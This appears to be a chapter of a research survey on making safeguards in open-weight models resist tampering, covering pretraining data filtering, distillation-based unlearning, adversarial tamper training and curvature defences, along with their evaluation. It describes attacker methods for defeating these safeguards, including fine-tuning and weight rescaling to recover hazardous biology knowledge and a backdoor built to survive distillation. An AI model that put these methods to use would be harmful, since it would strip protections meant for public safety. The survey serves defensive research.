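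## Filtered training data, distillation and tamper resistance

Purification methods require a developer to guess what a model has learned. The developer can avoid this by leaving the harmful material out of the training data. If the model already exists, the developer can instead make it behave safely and then train a new network on its outputs, or try to make further training so slow that attackers give up. All three approaches aim for tamper resistance, which means that an attacker would need a lot of time or money to remove the safeguards from released weights.

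### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on topics related to biological weapons from the training data, then pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Studies of safety training usually lack a clean model, meaning one that was never trained on the harmful material, and these models are close to that.

Their filter first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier can then select which flagged documents to remove. The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every flagged document. The weaker version does the same for most of pretraining, but uses the classifier in the final phase, which contains more scientific text.

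The table gives accuracy in percent. The biology questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of knowledge related to bioweapons, with the easiest-to-guess questions removed. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each answer scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
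| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 biology papers. The training ran for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and took 17 hours on two powerful GPUs. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

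Ten thousand steps is still not very many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the scarcity of good training data may be a bigger obstacle, since the benchmark and its collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

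Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with crimes. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another research group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that detailed scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, while complying with a request takes no precise knowledge. This fits the evidence that a pretrained model needs only a small change to start or stop refusing.

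Running the filter takes at most 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. A bigger drawback is that the developer has to choose the forbidden topics before pretraining, which took about 15,600 GPU-hours per model even at this modest size. The filter can also remove useful text. In a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents flagged by the word list were about the forbidden topics.

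### The filtered models after rescaling

In their October 2026 study, Rosati and colleagues rescaled the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered language model, which slowed its training, and also rescaled the strong-filter model. They trained each model on benchmark questions for 293 updates and kept 100 other questions for testing. The table gives the median number of updates each model needed to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and its final accuracy in percent.

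| Model | Updates to reach 60% | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Strong filter, as released | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter, rescaled | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

The filtered model, as released, learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model's weights removed the difference, and rescaling the unfiltered model's weights instead made the unfiltered model slower. Rosati and colleagues say in their introduction that the earlier resistance results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were scaled.

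Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one but didn't look for the scaling at which the unfiltered model learns fastest. If rescaling can also speed up the unfiltered model, the filtered model's disadvantage might return. The rescaled filtered model also finished six points behind the released unfiltered model on the held-out questions, although a gap of that size could be chance with 100 questions and three runs.

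The test was also much shorter than the original one and used questions instead of scientific papers. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. Still, the result shows that a gap in relearning speed isn't necessarily due to missing knowledge. It is not yet known whether the resistance over 10,000 steps would survive rescaling.

### Why removed information can return quickly

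Rosati and colleagues also explain why removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning. They measure information by mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are statistically independent. In their simplest example, the input $X$ is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is $X$ itself, and the model has one weight $a$ and outputs $aX$. At $a = 0$ the output is always zero, so it gives no information about the correct answer. The loss is

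$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

and its gradient at $a = 0$ is −1. A single update with a step size of 1 therefore takes $a$ to 1, where every answer is correct. The model learns this quickly because the input already contains everything the task needs.

Pretraining can give a real model a similar head start. Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model to sort news stories and then scrubbed its ability to tell two of the categories apart. The scrubbed model needed about 252 updates to relearn the distinction. A copy with the same pretraining that had never learned to sort news needed only 75, while a network with random weights hadn't succeeded after 1,000. The scrubbed model was therefore slower than a model that had never learned the task, but 252 updates would hardly delay an attacker. (The comparison isn't exact, because the scrubbed model was also much better at the remaining categories.)

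Safe training data can also teach a model most of what it needs for a harmful task. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. (A different Li proposed the safety version of the superficial alignment hypothesis.) Stating that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug when someone asks how to cause heart failure counts as harmful.

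Researchers trained small models from scratch on different versions of the data, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then fine-tuned them on a harmless task. The model whose pretraining data contained no harmful statements still answered 43.2% of the harmful questions. When the harmful statements were rewritten as warnings instead, the model answered 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome reduced the rate almost to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

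Their alternative is to have a classifier add a short verdict to the pretraining text after every hundred words or so, on whether the preceding passage is safe. An unsafe verdict is followed by a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop there. In the artificial world, this reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%. Li and colleagues also pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on ordinary educational text with verdicts added. They report that after both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded less often on this model than on a standard one.

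Li and colleagues study attackers who can fine-tune the model only through the company's service. An attacker who had the weights could presumably ignore the verdicts or train the model to label everything safe.

### Training a fresh student

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers already do this to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that distillation can also make the removal of a capability last longer (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025).

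They first tested whether matching a clean model's outputs is enough. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a clean control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the control.

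A model can therefore come very close to meeting Zhu and colleagues' condition for complete removal and still relapse quickly.

A developer who needs to remove a capability usually has no clean teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the capability with ordinary unlearning methods and distilled the resulting model into a new network. The students relearned the capability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Worse teachers produced less robust students. In one experiment, meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the best teacher scored 80% on the skills it should keep and 1.3% on those it should forget. Another teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less robust.

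Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model itself, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 it is a new random network. The student then learns from the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers 95% of that model's performance on the skills to keep.

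A larger $\alpha$ slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work, so the damage seems to matter more than the randomness. Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion similarly damages every weight before further training.

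UNDO's results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. The method slowed the return of hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.9 points on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but the method's best results still come from small models built for the experiment.

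### A backdoor that survives distillation

Distillation on clean images removes most backdoors because the trigger never appears in the student's training data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026; a different Lee) found an exception in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. Their attacker controls the teacher's training and ties the target class to a visual pattern that a few percent of ordinary images already contain. The student then trains on clean images that contain the pattern and on the teacher's wrong answers for them.

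In tests on ImageNet, BadNets had an attack success rate of 99.1% in the teacher and 0.1% in the student. Three other ordinary backdoors also fell below 1% in the student. The new backdoors succeeded 94.8% to 99.0% of the time in the students, depending on the networks and the type of pattern. They lowered the teachers' clean accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points.

The backdoor survived even when the student learned from a different collection of photographs. But when Lee and colleagues used a subset of ImageNet that left out the attacker's target class, attack success was zero. Distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's behaviour on the images used, so how well it works as a defence depends on those images. A defender who doesn't know the target class has no obvious way to choose them.

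The teachers in these tests still contained a working backdoor. A defender could purify the teacher first, as the language-model recipe starts with unlearning. But purification methods have trouble with backdoors that share features with ordinary images, and this attack is designed to use such features.

### Training against simulated attackers

Another approach is to include the retuning test in the training itself. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, begins with a model that already has a safeguard and repeats four steps:

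1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the harmful ability the copy has regained.
3. Compute the gradient that would reduce this ability in the copy.
4. Apply that gradient to the original weights, together with another that protects ordinary abilities.

The training loop is nested because each update to the model contains a whole simulated attack. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after an attack $A$, the method tries to minimise

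$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(A(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{keep}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{tamper}}$ is low if the attacked model still can't do the harmful task, $L_{\text{keep}}$ measures the loss of ordinary abilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Computing the exact gradient takes too much memory because it must account for how each weight affects every step of the attack. TAR therefore computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. PAM uses the same approximation but replaces the simulated attack with a straight-line shift in the weights.

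This procedure takes a lot of compute, and it prepares the model only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because of the compute it requires and its poor results in two earlier re-evaluations, one led by Qi and the other by Che. These studies found that TAR often failed to withstand fine-tuning. It also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

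*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) shows how much the result depends on the attacker's learning rate, or step size. It has the same lead author as the October work on rescaling. The table gives the average number of steps each model needed to exceed 60% accuracy on WMDP-Bio. RepNoise and RMU are two other methods for suppressing harmful knowledge, and "over 510" means that the model didn't reach 60% in the time allowed.

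| Model | Accuracy at start | Rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9 | Over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 40.8 | Not tested | Not tested | Over 510 | 126 |

At the lowest rate, TAR looks extremely robust, because accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. At ten times that rate, the attack succeeded in 66 steps, which is very little training. TAR still withstood the attack for longer than RMU and RepNoise at the higher rates, so it provides some resistance.

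The filtered model shows the same pattern. It withstood 510 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but only about 126 at three times that rate. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack used a rate between the two, $2\times10^{-5}$, but the tests also differed in other ways, so the results aren't directly comparable. The February comparison didn't include the unfiltered version of the same model, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from filtering.

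### Limits on slowing training down

The February study also examines whether a developer could deliberately make fine-tuning slow. One way is to increase the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the gradient changes as the weights change. High curvature forces an attacker to take small steps, because large ones overshoot and increase the loss.

As a made-up example, suppose a model has two weights and the loss

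$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(K u^2 + v^2\right),$$

where the attacker needs to bring $v$ to zero. Gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below $2/K$. With a step size of $1/K$, each update multiplies $v$ by $1 - 1/K$. It then takes 69 updates to halve $v$ if $K$ is 100, and 6,931 if $K$ is 10,000. The attacker's target hasn't changed, but the steep direction $u$ limits progress towards it.

Rosati and colleagues use this effect in SpecDef, a method that adjusts the weights so that the curvature becomes very large while the model's ordinary outputs stay almost the same. At a strong enough setting, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B made it collapse at every learning rate they tried. They count this as a successful defence because a broken model is no use to the attacker. SpecDef is quick to apply, but it also blocks legitimate fine-tuning.

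Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the resources needed grow linearly with the model's size. In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, undoing the strongest version of the defence took about ten times as many weights as the defended model had, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A determined attacker could easily handle the larger model and slower training.

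Under fairly standard assumptions about the network, the limit applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence. These methods could still protect against accidents. A developer who unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose has no reason to look for a way around the defence, so even a modest obstacle could prevent this.

### What a fair tampering test has to vary

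The learning rate is the easiest setting to vary, and testing only one can make a weak defence look strong. In their distillation study, Lee and colleagues try several rates and report the most successful attack at each number of steps. Reporting the average would overstate the defence's strength, because a real attacker can keep the best result.

A test also has to include enough fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies of recovering hazardous biological knowledge through fine-tuning. Four used at most 20 steps, and the longest used 3,000. Reporting accuracy throughout fine-tuning is more useful than reporting only the final accuracy, because two models can finish with the same accuracy after relearning at very different speeds.

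Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, summarise such a curve in one number. They take the model's error on the forgotten data after each step, subtract the lowest error it could reach, and add up the results:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left(\text{error}_t - \text{error}_{\min}\right).$$

The delay is the sum of the excess errors over the first few measurements. Errors of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 give a delay of 1.3, while errors of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 give 2.2. The delay still depends on the training recipe. Tran and Woo also designed an unlearning method to increase the delay, but their theory gives only an upper limit on it, and raising that limit doesn't guarantee slower relearning.

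The attacker's data should also vary, from ordinary text to papers on the forbidden subject and questions like those in the test, because each can give a different result. Circuit breaking, for example, failed even when the attacker trained on Wikipedia articles. Training on questions can also teach a model to guess well without learning any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and three language models all answered 32% of the questions correctly without seeing the question itself.

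This may have affected the February comparison, where the filtered model reached 62%. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had scored only 53% on the full benchmark before any attack, so at least some of the filtered model's gain probably came from something other than the knowledge that filtering had removed.

Rescaling matters most when it takes the attacker little effort. In one run with the scrubbed news model, it cut relearning from 280 updates to 25 without changing any answers. A tester should therefore find the scaling and learning rate at which each model relearns fastest, including the clean or unfiltered control. Tuning these settings for only one model can create a false difference between the two or hide a real one.

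Some developers now attack their own models before releasing them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what it could do. This tests how dangerous the model could become, which matters most for a release, as well as how long its safeguards last. O'Brien and colleagues note that the paper doesn't give the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the test was.
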